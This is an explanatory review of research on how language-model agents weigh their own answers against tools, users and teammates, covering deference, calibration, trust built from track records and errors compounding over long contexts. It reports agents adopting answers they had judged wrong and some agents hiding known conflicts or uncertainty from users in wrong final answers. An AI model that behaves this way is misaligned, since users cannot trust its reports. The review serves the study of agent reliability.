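To estimate how much weight models give their initial odds, Kawada and Kellis gave nine open models, with about 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, arithmetic problems such as 4 × 28 + 15. They recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the right answer and several wrong answers, then showed it one of the wrong answers and recorded the probabilities again. The weight is the slope relating the later log-odds to the earlier ones within the same problem. It was between 0.20 and 0.65, so every model gave its initial odds less weight than a Bayesian would. In 51 other combinations of model and problem type, including word problems, logic and physics, the weight was between 0.13 and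 0.69.

In every model, the weight was lower when the wrong answer came from a tool (0.00 to 0.44) than when it came from a user (0.30 to 0.85). For Gemma-4-E4B, the weight with a tool was zero, so the model's earlier confidence made no difference to the outcome.

The law is an approximation, because a message also changes the probabilities of answers it didn't propose. Estimating the weight requires access to the model's answer probabilities, so the weight is unknown for the commercial models that Yang and colleagues tested.

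A model with a low prior weight can still be much more open to some suggestions than to others. Gemma-4-31B accepted 65% of suggestions that matched its own most common mistake on a problem, but only 6% of comparable wrong answers that it hadn't produced itself. In all nine models, the common mistake usually had more support than the correct answer before any message arrived. An agent therefore puts up little resistance to a source that shares its errors. But a low weight also makes it easier for a good source to correct the agent when its initial favourite is wrong.

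The weight compounds when several messages arrive, because each message updates the odds left by the previous one. With a weight of 0.4, the agent's initial odds would have a weight of 0.16 after two messages and 0.064 after three. Tests with two messages broadly fitted the law. Models gave later messages more weight, and a second message that agreed with the first added less than the first had, though models mostly discounted exact repetitions.

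### What the law leaves out

In the law, how strongly a message pushes the model depends on how the source is presented, how capable the model is on that problem, what the model would conclude if it checked the proposed answer, and details such as the size of the error. The agent's own track record is not a factor. Kawada and Kellis estimated capability from 48 separate attempts that the model never saw, and they tested each problem without a history of earlier ones. The law therefore describes how a model weighs a message before any streak, but doesn't predict whether a streak would change that.

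In Bayesian reasoning, a streak of successes should raise the agent's initial odds and leave the law's prior weight at one. In a real model, it might instead raise the weight or weaken the push from the source. Any of these changes would make the agent keep its answer more often, but a developer could tell them apart, because higher initial odds would be visible before the source's message arrived. A weaker push would raise the log-odds of keeping the answer by the same amount on every item, while a higher weight would raise them most on items where the agent was already confident.

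### Using an answer after rejecting it

An agent may use a wrong answer even when it can recognise that the answer is wrong. Kawada and Kellis showed this with logic puzzles in which the solver must assign "true" or "false" to each variable so that every clause in a list holds. Such an assignment is hard to find but easy to check clause by clause. In one trial, the model judged whether a given assignment worked. In a separate trial, a tool or user proposed the same assignment and the model had to solve the puzzle.

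When they could show their working, 11 of the 12 models rejected at least 90% of the invalid assignments. But when given the same assignments as proposed solutions, the 12 models adopted 93% to 100% of the ones they had rejected. Qwen3-32B rejected every invalid assignment and then adopted them all. On physics and biology problems, adoption after a rejection ranged more widely, from 42% to 99% where the checks were informative.

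The models had no memory of their rejections, so they could benefit from the check only by repeating it. Most of them apparently didn't, since ten of the 12 typically used at most 33 of the 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text) available for reasoning on the science problems. Gemma-4-31B used more, and it adopted wrong answers 45% of the time in the third of cases where it reasoned least, compared with 21% in the third where it reasoned most.

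Too little reasoning may be only part of the explanation. In arithmetic, a wrong last digit is an easily checked sign of an error, and Kawada and Kellis could detect from the internal activations of both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B whether a proposed answer had the right last digit. Altering the activations along the direction that encoded this information changed Gemma's decisions but barely affected Llama's, so Llama contained the information but didn't use it when choosing an answer.

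### When deferring is the better policy

An agent can be right to defer to a tool almost completely if the tool is much more accurate than the agent. *When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) tested agents that sorted research papers into 40 subject areas with the help of a graph neural network, a model that learns from how the papers cite each other. The agent running on Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as the network 97.6% to 99.2% of the time. Agreement rose with model size, from 60% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 98% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

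The accuracy figures make what Wang and Vemuri call blind deference look more reasonable than the name suggests. Without tools, the 7-billion-parameter agent was right on 16% to 42% of papers, depending on how similar their neighbours in the citation network were, while the tool was right on 30% to 71%. The smallest agent that could use the tool departed from its answers more often, and this greater self-trust made the agent less accurate than the tool.

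The larger agent's real failing was that it didn't check when to doubt the network. It could have requested a score meant to flag papers the network had probably misclassified, but in 83% of cases it made only one call, for the label. Even so, it may not have been able to do much better. Wang and Vemuri built several rules for deciding when to override the network, using features such as the network's confidence, and estimated that such rules could recover at most a third of the accuracy lost by not picking the best available method for each paper. The prompt also told agents to consult their tools, and all the models came from one family.

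Deference becomes costly when the source is bad, but how costly depends on what the agent can do without it. *Don't Blindly Trust It* scored answers to questions that require combining several facts on a scale from 0 to 100, based on word overlap with the right answer:

| Model | No evidence | Misleading evidence | Faithful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.7 | 2.8 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.3 | 4.7 | 44.8 |
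| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.9 | 0.1 | 39.1 |

GPT-4o would have gained about 50 points if it had ignored the misleading evidence and answered from its own knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B would have gained less than 3, because it could answer so few of the questions without searching. When only the early evidence was misleading and later searches returned faithful results, Qwen2.5-7B recovered to 39.1, so it could correct early errors by searching again, without having to rely on its own memory.

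### Unneeded calls and unread evidence

An agent also shows how much it trusts itself when it decides whether to call a tool. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) compared models' accuracy on school mathematics problems with and without tools. On problems that six leading models usually solved alone, access to tools lowered average accuracy from 93.2% to 86.4%. On problems they usually failed, it raised accuracy from 16.4% to 46.0%. Part of both changes may be regression to the mean, because the researchers appear to have sorted the problems using the same tool-free runs that served as the baseline.

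The clearer result is that tool use hardly depended on need. The six models called tools 0.53 times per easy problem and 0.58 times per hard one. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved in more than 90% of 1,024 attempts without tools, yet it often made none on problems it solved in less than 20% of those attempts.

Zeng and colleagues attribute tool overuse partly to training that rewards only a correct final answer and so doesn't penalize unneeded calls. When they also rewarded efficiency, tool calls fell by 67% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 61% in a 32-billion-parameter one, with no loss of accuracy.

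Agents can also neglect good evidence that is available to them. In Engländer and colleagues' tests with planted solutions, agents on command-line tasks came across the complete solution in 79% to 81% of runs but used it in only 37% to 50% of cases. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) reports similar behavior with a water chemistry simulator. When three GPT-5 models had to open the simulator's long report to read it, they left it unopened in 42% to 60% of runs and answered from a data file they had created. The file held the same value with more digits, and in one example the agent truncated the number and chose the wrong option. The agents computed the right value about as often as when the report appeared directly in their context, but they gave it as their answer less often.

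These agents missed the evidence or failed to act on it, rather than reading an answer and judging it wrong. Agents seem to wrongly reject a tool's output less often when it is a direct answer. In Yang and colleagues' tests with uncorrupted tools, six models answered correctly 94% of the time with search and 99.8% with the code executor.

### Why confident agents still defer

Agents can be both overconfident and quick to give up their own answers because their stated confidence usually refers to the final answer, which they may have taken from a source. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured Qwen2.5-3B's confidence on questions that it got wrong in each of three set-ups: without tools, with tools, and after training to use them. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence in these wrong answers rose from 88% without tools to 90% with a search tool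 and 95% after training. That increase reflects more trust in the search results, or in having searched, rather than in what the model already knew.

Confidence in wrong answers fell instead on mathematics problems with a code interpreter, from 97% to 87% on one competition set. Xuan and colleagues suggest that running code gives a model clear feedback, while search results can make weak answers look well supported. They tested search only on factual questions and code only on mathematics, so the type of question could also explain the difference.

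An agent can be very sure of its own answer and still defer, because the prior weight limits how much that certainty counts. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) examined this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, using two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. After a model chose an option, they told it what another model had supposedly answered and how accurate that model was. A Bayesian who is 80% sure of an answer and hears the opposite from a source that is right 70% of the time should become 63% sure. The models moved too far when advice opposed them, and overweighted it much more than advice that agreed with them. They also stuck to their first answer when they could see it, which a later section covers.

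Finally, an agent can notice a problem without letting it affect the answer. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) scored agents on whether they identified a conflict, tried again to resolve it, and told the user about any remaining uncertainty. Agents mentioned the conflicting answers most often in the first tenth of a run. Some of the more accurate agents recognised conflicts during a run but expressed no doubt in final answers that were wrong.

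Conflicts between passages were also hard to resolve. A coding agent running on GPT-5 answered 3% of questions correctly when two passages contradicted each other, compared with 58% when they agreed.

### What more self-trust would change

Suppose an agent's answer conflicts with a source's in 100 cases, and the agent is right in 30 of them and the source in 70. If the agent sides with the source 80% of the time regardless of who is right, it gets 56 + 6 = 62 correct. If a streak of successes then lowers this override rate to 60%, it gets 42 + 12 = 54 correct. The lower rate would look like progress in a test that contained only corrupted outputs, but the agent's decisions here have become worse.

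If the agent is right in 70 of the conflicts instead, the same change raises its score from 38 to 46. If it is right in 30 and sides with itself more often only in those 30, so that it keeps half of its correct answers, its score rises from 62 to 71.

That last kind of improvement requires the agent to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Raising the prior weight from 0.4 to 0.7 in the earlier example would raise the agent's final confidence in its own figure from 41% to 73%, whether that figure was correct or the agent's most common mistake. On the latitude questions, the AUROC of Gemma 3 12B's initial confidence was 0.88, so giving that confidence more weight should protect many more right answers than wrong ones. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested could hardly tell good patches from bad ones, so a higher weight would protect both almost equally.

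At step 40, a typical current agent would probably report the finance table's $4.61 million and not mention that its own calculation gave $4.18 million. The table's figure is the better of the two if the table is right 90% of the time. If a streak of successes only made the agent more stubborn, it would report $4.18 million instead, and the user still wouldn't know about the $430,000 gap.

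## What records of success and failure do to agents' confidence and checking

The defaults measured so far come from agents with no history of success or failure. To measure a streak's effect, an experimenter would give copies of an agent different records of their own successes, then put each copy in the same conflict with the same source. None of the studies closest to this question does that. Some give an agent its own record but no conflict, others vary a teammate's record, and the rest lengthen a conversation without telling the agent how well it is doing. So there is no direct evidence on how a streak affects the way an agent handles a conflict, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

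### Learning to decline contracts

Barkan and colleagues came closest to studying an agent's own record. They offered models coding contracts that paid $1 for a success and cost $1 for a failure. The contracts drew on 271 Python tasks that every model in the original test group had solved and 193 that every one had failed. Each model went through all 512 possible orders of these two kinds of task across nine contracts. Before each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it had one attempt and then saw the result and its running profit. If it declined, it earned nothing and didn't find out whether it would have succeeded.

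An agent breaks even on average whether it accepts every contract or declines them all. A perfect predictor would accept half and earn an average of $0.50 per offer. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first. GPT-4.1's acceptance rate barely changed, and its profit stayed near zero. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

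The models that earned more had hardly improved at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones. AUROC rose only slightly for most models and fell for several of the smaller ones. A model can raise its average profit per offer just by accepting fewer contracts, because that profit is half the difference between the share of solvable contracts it accepts and the share of unsolvable contracts it accepts.

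Suppose a model accepts any contract it thinks it has at least a 70% chance of completing. It gives an estimate of 85% to seven in ten solvable contracts and three in ten unsolvable ones, and 75% to all the rest. At first it accepts everything and breaks even. After some failures, it lowers every estimate by 10 percentage points. Now it accepts only the contracts it originally rated at 85%. These are half of all offers, and 70% of them succeed, so it earns $0.20 per offer. Its AUROC is still 0.70, because it ranks the contracts in the same order. It is also still overconfident, with an average estimate of 70% when the true rate is 50%.

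The real models behaved much like this. All of them still overestimated their chances at the ninth contract. A simple threshold on the stated probability predicted nearly all of their decisions. A modest fall in confidence led to many more refusals, so many stated probabilities must have been just above the threshold. The thresholds were higher than the 50% that would maximise average profit, and this caution offset some of the overconfidence.

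### Why the contracts don't isolate streaks

The published figures for each position in the sequence average over every history, from unbroken success to unbroken failure. Only two of the 512 sequences begin with eight solvable contracts. The appendices report confidence and profit for each contract number, but don't separate runs of successes from other histories.

A reanalysis could do so in part. Contracts six to eight were all solvable in 64 of the sequences and all unsolvable in another 64, and Barkan and colleagues released their code. But a declined contract leaves no result, so a model's streak depended on which contracts it accepted. In the example above, the more selective model succeeds on 70% of the contracts it accepts, although it could complete only half of those offered. If it treated 70% as its success rate on all the contracts offered, it would become less selective again.

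One analysis in the appendices groups decisions by the model's profit so far (its successes minus its failures). For most models, risk aversion was roughly constant from a loss of $2 upwards. This implies that they required about the same stated probability before accepting a contract, whether they were slightly behind or well ahead. When they had lost more than $2, they required a lower probability. A record of net successes therefore didn't seem to make the models bolder at a given level of confidence. It may still have changed their confidence, which this analysis takes as given.

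Barkan and colleagues also told the models in the prompt that a failure on an accepted contract "indicates that you were overconfident and should be more judicious in the future". They gave no matching advice about successes, so the experiment may overstate how much models learn from failures when nobody tells them to. They also prevented the models from reasoning before they answered, in order to get estimates in advance. The newest models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in 2025 and are now old.

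### Confidence that grows during a task

Barkan and colleagues also tested ten models on 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, they told it how many it had used and asked for its chance of eventually fixing the bug. The instructions said that the models were being tested on the accuracy of these estimates, not on their repairs.

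Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned about each task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the group, became much less overconfident. Easy tasks dropping out of the average can't explain the rise, because the researchers carried each finished task's last estimate forward.

For the Sonnet models, AUROC first rose and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence grew quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail, so the gap between the two widened early and then narrowed. Most of the OpenAI models became somewhat better at distinguishing successes from failures as they worked. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

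These agents had no verified record to learn from. They could see what their commands returned, but nobody told them whether the repair was on the right track. The Sonnet models may have treated completed steps as progress, much as the sales agent might treat its 11 self-judged steps. Other models' confidence can move in the opposite direction, as Claude Opus 4.5's estimates did in the tests by Kaddour and colleagues, although there a separate copy of the model made the judgement.

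An agent's confidence is sometimes much more informative late in a run than earlier. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer difficult questions by searching the web, and asked for a confidence score at every step. The final score had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, none of the uncertainty measures they tried averaged more than 0.60, and at the 90% mark all were still below 0.70.

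Part of the reason is that agents often gave up on one line of search and began another. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, 87% of runs included at least one switch, and the average was 8.5 per run. In one run, an agent looking for a headmaster who became an ambassador reported 70% confidence after its first search, but later abandoned that approach. It added the detail that he had taught a future Nobel laureate, and ended with the right man at 95% confidence. After the last switch in a run, confidence became steadily more closely related to the outcome.

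Compared with its average over the first 70% of a run, final confidence was 15 percentage points higher in successful runs and 6 points lower in failed ones. If a third of runs succeed, these changes nearly cancel, and average confidence rises by only 1 point. A developer who tracked only the average would miss that confidence had become much more informative about whether a run would succeed. In the Sonnet models' coding runs, average confidence rose while confidence became worse at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones, so the gap in confidence between the two needs monitoring.

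### Checking a reliable teammate less

Whether an agent uses resources to check an answer is stronger evidence of its trust than what it says. Chen (2026) used this idea in *Trust Between AI Agents* to measure how agents respond to a teammate's record. Four agents must assemble a four-part password to escape from a room, and each knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle. For the other puzzles, an agent sees the names of the agents that endorse an answer, but not the answer itself.

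In each round, an agent can pass, spend one of its four coins to see and solve a puzzle, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees everyone still alive, and an incorrect one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Surviving agents keep their unspent coins. Three of the four agents run on the model under test. The fourth, D, follows a script that determines in which games its answer is wrong.

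Some models check a lot regardless of who their teammates are, so Chen measured the effect of the record against a no-history baseline, in which the same model had no memory of earlier games. The table gives the average number of checks per game, counting only games in which D was right.

| Model | No history | D always right | Change | D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
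| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

The first four models clearly cut their checking after a run of good games. (Chen's main text and appendix differ on whether the drop for GPT-5.4-mini could be due to chance.) The agents sometimes cited the record as their reason. One running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that earlier games had "established a perfectly reliable coordination pattern".

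But the fall is in checks on the whole team, not just on D. Without a history, GPT-5.1 aimed only about 7% of its checks at D's puzzle, so nearly all the checks it dropped were on copies of itself. Those copies and the agent itself were also building up good records. The agents may have come to trust D, the whole team, themselves or the routine, and we can't tell which from the total number of checks. Games also end sooner when someone volunteers in the first round. Without a history, agents usually reach D's puzzle in the second or third round, so a shorter game leaves less time for checks on D.

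Checking less helped in this game. GPT-5.1 had the highest score under every schedule of failures, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest. Rounds in which nobody volunteered accounted for 99% of the deaths among Gemini 2.5 Flash's agents. The result depends heavily on the rules, which penalize delay, and on a teammate that was wrong in at most three games out of 11. An agent that is about to send a payment usually loses much less by waiting than an agent in this game does.

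### Early, late, clustered and spread failures

When teammate D made an error in the first game and was right in the next ten, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 did not reduce their checks as much as they did with a perfect teammate. Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't reduce its checks at all. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the early error made no difference to its total number of checks. Agents were never told that D was wrong. They could infer it only from seeing that two answers to the same puzzle had different endorsers, or that a volunteer had died.

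Models also directed their suspicion differently. After the early error, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D, up from 7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 3% to 28%. The two Claude models kept aiming about a quarter of their checks at D. Chen reports how they responded to other patterns of failure:

| Games in which D was wrong | Opus 4.6: checks per game | Opus 4.6: share aimed at D | Sonnet 4.6: checks per game | Sonnet 4.6: share aimed at D |
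|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 12% | 2.20 | 24% |
| 1 | 2.11 | 25% | 2.19 | 25% |
| 1 and 2 | 2.23 | 53% | 2.13 | 57% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2.59 | 59% | 2.15 | 45% |
| 4 and 5 | 2.51 | 27% | 2.87 | 39% |
| 1 and 5 | 2.27 | 37% | 2.11 | 24% |

Failures in games 4 and 5 reduced trust that had already formed. Opus checked 89% more than it did with a perfect teammate, and Sonnet checked 30% more. Two failures together at the very start drew a far larger share of the checks to D than two failures spread over games 1 and 5, though the total number of checks was almost the same.

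Chen argues that an agent that only counted failures would not behave this way, since the spread pattern has just as many failures and its last one is more recent. But clustering can matter to a rational agent. In the earlier example of an agent whose reliability may switch to a lasting bad state, two failures in a row after a long clean run raised the probability of a switch to 93%. With three successes between the two failures, the probability was only 69%. Strong suspicion that persists through many later successes would be hard to justify in that model.

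The figures for failures in games 4 and 5 are not directly comparable with the others, because they include three games before anything had gone wrong. In games 9 to 11, when all the failures were well in the past, Opus aimed 39% of its checks at D if the failures had come mid-run and 55% if they had come at the start. Opus seems to have been less suspicious of D when D had started well. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro instead aimed a larger share of their checks at D after mid-run failures than after early ones (92% against 82% for GPT-5.1, and 43% against 21% for Gemini 3.1 Pro). There were ten runs for each pattern of failures and five for the perfect teammate, so differences between models could easily be due to chance.

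### Right direction, wrong amount

An agent can respond to a record and still respond too much or too little. To find out which, Chu and Huang calculated the best possible choice at every point in their simulated collaborations. For an action *a* after a history *h*, the expected total cost is

*Q*(*h*, *a*) = E[*c* | *h*, *a*] + Σₒ *P*(*o* | *h*, *a*) *V*(*h*, *a*, *o*)

Here *c* is the immediate cost, *o* is what the agent might observe next, and *V* is the lowest expected cost from then on. The best action has the smallest *Q*. The calculation starts at the last of the three decisions and works backwards, so it takes into account what the agent would learn about its partner from each action.

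In 36 pairs of cases, the researchers kept the earlier actions fixed and changed either what the agent had learned about its partner or how the partner worked. The best action differed between the two cases in 31 pairs and stayed the same in five. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash all changed their choice in those 31 pairs and kept it in the other five. But Gemini chose the best action in both cases in only 35 pairs, Claude in 31 and DeepSeek in 34.

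In one task, for example, models chose a contract for a partner. The cheapest choice was to keep a basic contract after the partner succeeded and to switch to one that paid for performance after a failure. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 5 instead chose the performance contract after a success and an even more protective guaranteed contract after a failure. They were right to become more cautious after the failure, but they were too cautious in both cases. Both models would have passed a test that measured only whether trust changed with the record.

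Qwen3.8 27B made the best choice at all three stages in only 57% of all the collaborations, compared with 97% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Poor estimates of the partner's reliability explain only some of the errors. In 24 of the collaborations, Chu and Huang also gave each model the exact probabilities implied by the record. GPT-6 Luna then corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight but made five new ones.

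Models also differed in whether they arranged their work to learn about a partner. In 15 collaborations, including the earlier example of the two route advisers, the best first step gave up a small saving to get useful information. GPT-5.6 Sol took that step every time, Claude Sonnet 5 once and Claude Haiku 4.5 never. Seven of these situations had a matching version in which the agent could buy the information as an explicit audit. Claude Sonnet 5 bought all seven audits, though it rarely gave up a little efficiency to get similar information from ordinary work. Counting an agent's checks can therefore mislead about how much it tries to learn.

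### Why trust in a partner may not carry over to oneself

When an agent and a teammate disagree, less checking can favor either one's answer. The agent ends up using the teammate's answer if it stops checking the teammate, but keeps its own if it stops checking itself. If 39 smooth steps made the sales agent less inclined to check either its own sums or the finance table, it would make fewer queries but would have no more help choosing between $4.18 million and $4.61 million.

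An agent's check of its own work is also likely to be less independent than its check of a teammate's. If it checks a teammate's sum by doing the sum itself, it will miss a mistake only if it makes the same one. When it repeats its own sum, it may well repeat its mistake. In Chen's game, paying a coin bought a fairly independent answer, but an agent that reviews its own work may only be judging itself successful again.

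Chen's agents carried a short running summary from game to game, and Chu and Huang's models read outcomes and probabilities in a prompt, but much of an agent's record of itself is its own earlier prose, placed in its own turns. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this placement alone raises a model's confidence in an answer. A run of successes that an agent recorded itself might therefore raise its confidence more than the same results from a partner would.

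Mirtaheri and colleagues found that agents ran fewer test queries in database repairs, which is the nearest comparison for an agent's checks on its own work. The drop is in the same direction as Chen's result, but it may reflect copying, and no source contradicted the agents' answers.

### Drift without feedback

*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) tested whether continuing a conversation is enough to raise a model's confidence, even without any successes. Three models were asked a question and then given four neutral requests, such as to elaborate or to explain their reasoning. Between the first turn and the fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell by 3.2 percentage points on average. GPT-5.2's rose by 0.7 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.1, and both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

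Nearly all the change was on open-ended questions, where Claude's confidence fell from about 87% to 78%. Confidence on factual questions stayed close to 100%. Each model answered only 15 questions in this condition, five of each type. One of the follow-ups also asked what the model was most and least confident about, which might itself encourage hedging.

The study also reports that calibration deteriorates over a conversation, but those figures look unreliable. When Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the same questions in separate conversations, its calibration error apparently fell from 0.327 the first time to 0.005 the second. The model had no memory of the first conversation, so it can't have learned from it. A change in how the answers were scored is a more plausible explanation.

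In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated the length of a conversation from its content. Four older open models had to identify a city or an object from a series of hints. At some point, the researchers replaced the next real hint with an empty exchange, such as asking whether the hint was valid and answering yes. They then asked the model whether its current answer was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence.

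In the city game, the empty exchange raised this measure from 74% to 85% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 67% for Qwen2.5 72B. For the Llama model, a real hint raised it by less, to 83%. The other two models showed no clear change. In the object game, empty exchanges lowered the measure by about 4 percentage points on average.

The wording of the confidence question also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues asked whether the hints so far were sufficient to establish the answer, confidence often fell after an empty exchange. Llama 3.1 70B's confidence in the city game fell from 14% to 3%. As a conversation gets longer, a model might therefore seem surer of its answer but less sure that it has enough evidence for it. The question about evidence is probably more useful to an agent deciding whether to check.

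### After wins and losses

Betting experiments come closer to isolating the effect of a streak, because researchers can see what a model does immediately after each outcome. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six small or older models play a slot machine that paid three times the stake 30% of the time. Each bet lost 10% of the stake on average, so the best policy was to stop at once.

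When models in the study could choose their stake, they raised the share of their balance that they bet by an average of 28% after one win and 58% after one loss. These are relative changes, so a 58% rise takes a bet from 10% of the balance to about 16%. Stakes also rose after runs of two to five wins or losses.

The increase after wins is weaker evidence than it seems, because Lee and colleagues counted any fall as zero before averaging. A model that ignored outcomes and tossed a coin each round to decide whether to bet 10% or 20% of its balance would go from 10% to 20% a quarter of the time. Each of those moves is a rise of 100% and every other case counts as zero, so its average rise would be 25%, close to the reported figure for wins.

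Losses also raise the measure even when the stake stays the same, because $10 is a larger share of a smaller balance. With a fixed stake, that effect produced a rise of only 10%, so most of the 58% must come from something else. The models probably responded more strongly to losses than to wins, like a gambler trying to win money back. But the outcomes were pure chance, so a win was not evidence of the model's ability, and a larger stake does not necessarily mean more confidence.

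Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, studied failures that interrupt a long run of successes. Three small open models repeated a simple tool call that failed at rates from 20% down to 0.01%. When a model had to explain each failure immediately, its stated confidence rose unevenly as failures became rarer, from about 53% at the highest failure rate to between the 70s and 90s at the lowest rates.

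This is thin evidence that longer runs of success make models surer of themselves. The rise appeared with only one of the five ways of asking for explanations. The original runs produced no failures at the three lowest failure rates, so Mao added runs that forced one. The successes and failures also came from the tool, not from the model's reasoning. When it wasn't asked for an explanation, Llama 3.1 8B sometimes gradually lowered its stated confidence as the trials went on.

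### From confidence to action

A change in confidence matters only if it changes what an agent does. In the contract experiment, stated probabilities predicted decisions well, but something else could have influenced both. To test for a causal link, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, changed the confidence of Gemma 3 27B by altering its internal activations. They gave the model multiple-choice questions with an extra option to abstain. They took the average difference in activations between questions on which it was confident and questions on which it wasn't, and added or subtracted that difference while it answered 500 new questions.

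The model abstained on 66.5% of questions at the strongest setting that lowered its confidence, and on 7.0% at the strongest setting that raised it. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59% to 54%. Over all 500 questions, right answers therefore rose from about 20% to 50%, and wrong answers from about 14% to 43%. Raising confidence added almost as many wrong answers as right ones, because the increase didn't depend on whether the model knew the answer.

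This may not be an effect of confidence. The researchers judged how confident the model was on a question by how much more probability it gave to its best answer than to abstaining, so their intervention may also have pushed the model directly towards answering. In their own analysis, about two-thirds of the effect came from probability shifting from abstaining to the answers, which is very close to the behaviour they wanted to explain.

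Other results in the same study support the idea that confidence affects whether a model abstains. GPT-4o's confidence in an answer, measured when it couldn't abstain, was a much better predictor of whether it would later abstain than the question's difficulty was. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. When Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain below a given level of confidence, the models abstained more often when that level was higher.

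None of these tests included a rival answer from a tool, and an agent's confidence may matter much less once it has read one. Suppose a streak raises the sales agent's confidence in its $4.18 million figure from 70% to 90% before it looks at the finance table. That might make it skip the table. If it does look, and the table favours the other figure by 9 to 1, a Bayesian agent would end up 50% confident in its own figure, compared with 21% without the streak. An agent with a prior weight of 0.2, the lowest average that Kawada and Kellis measured, would end up at 15% instead of 12%.

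## How earlier work in the context changes later reasoning

A track record can change what an agent does even if the agent draws no conclusion from it about its own reliability. Training teaches a language model to continue text in a likely way, and at step 40 the text includes steps 1 to 39. If correct work is usually followed by more correct work, a history of correct steps may make the next step more accurate, as well as being evidence that the agent will succeed.

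This would give agents a hot hand. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of steps while its history is clean and on 5% once the history contains an error. Its successes will come in runs even though its weights never change. The easy and hard projects described earlier produce the same pattern because they differ in difficulty. To tell the two causes apart, a developer can give the next step to a copy of the agent with the errors removed from its history. The copy will do better if the old errors are causing new ones, and just as badly if the project is hard.

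### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to add its value to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in this test, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

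The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, controlled what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the latest addition, so an old mistake couldn't make a later answer wrong just by carrying over. If the history gave the total as 48 when it should have been 40, and the next word was worth 15, 63 counted as correct.

Models became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in their history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Length alone also did some harm, since smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when every earlier answer was right. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they too got worse as errors were added.

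In this task, a clean history preserved accuracy but did not raise it. A history can raise accuracy when it contains useful information, as the earlier attempts did in the experiments by Mirtaheri and colleagues. Even a small change in accuracy matters over a long task. If accuracy per step is a constant *p*, an agent has a 50% chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps without an error. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 34 at 98%.

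The invented wrong totals had the same format as ordinary answers, and nothing marked them as wrong. An agent that judges its own steps could therefore count errors as successes, and those errors could make later steps worse. If some of the sales agent's 11 self-judged steps are wrong, its log will still show 39 successes, and the agent may become more confident even though it is making more mistakes.

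Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, found that a decline in accuracy over a long conversation can be hard to notice from the replies. Three models tracked budgets, stock and similar quantities over 100 turns. With the full conversation in context, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns, although the questions did not get harder. The replies' coherence fell far less. Accuracy stayed 52 to 59 percentage points higher when a program replaced the conversation with a correct summary of the current quantities, but that summary also did much of the tracking for the models.

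Reasoning before each answer removed self-conditioning in Sinha and colleagues' task. Qwen3 models with "thinking" mode on were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer to those answers, which may be why the errors had no effect. Telling models to recheck the total each turn was less reliable. It helped Gemma 3 models at first but filled their context windows sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models often made mistakes while rechecking.

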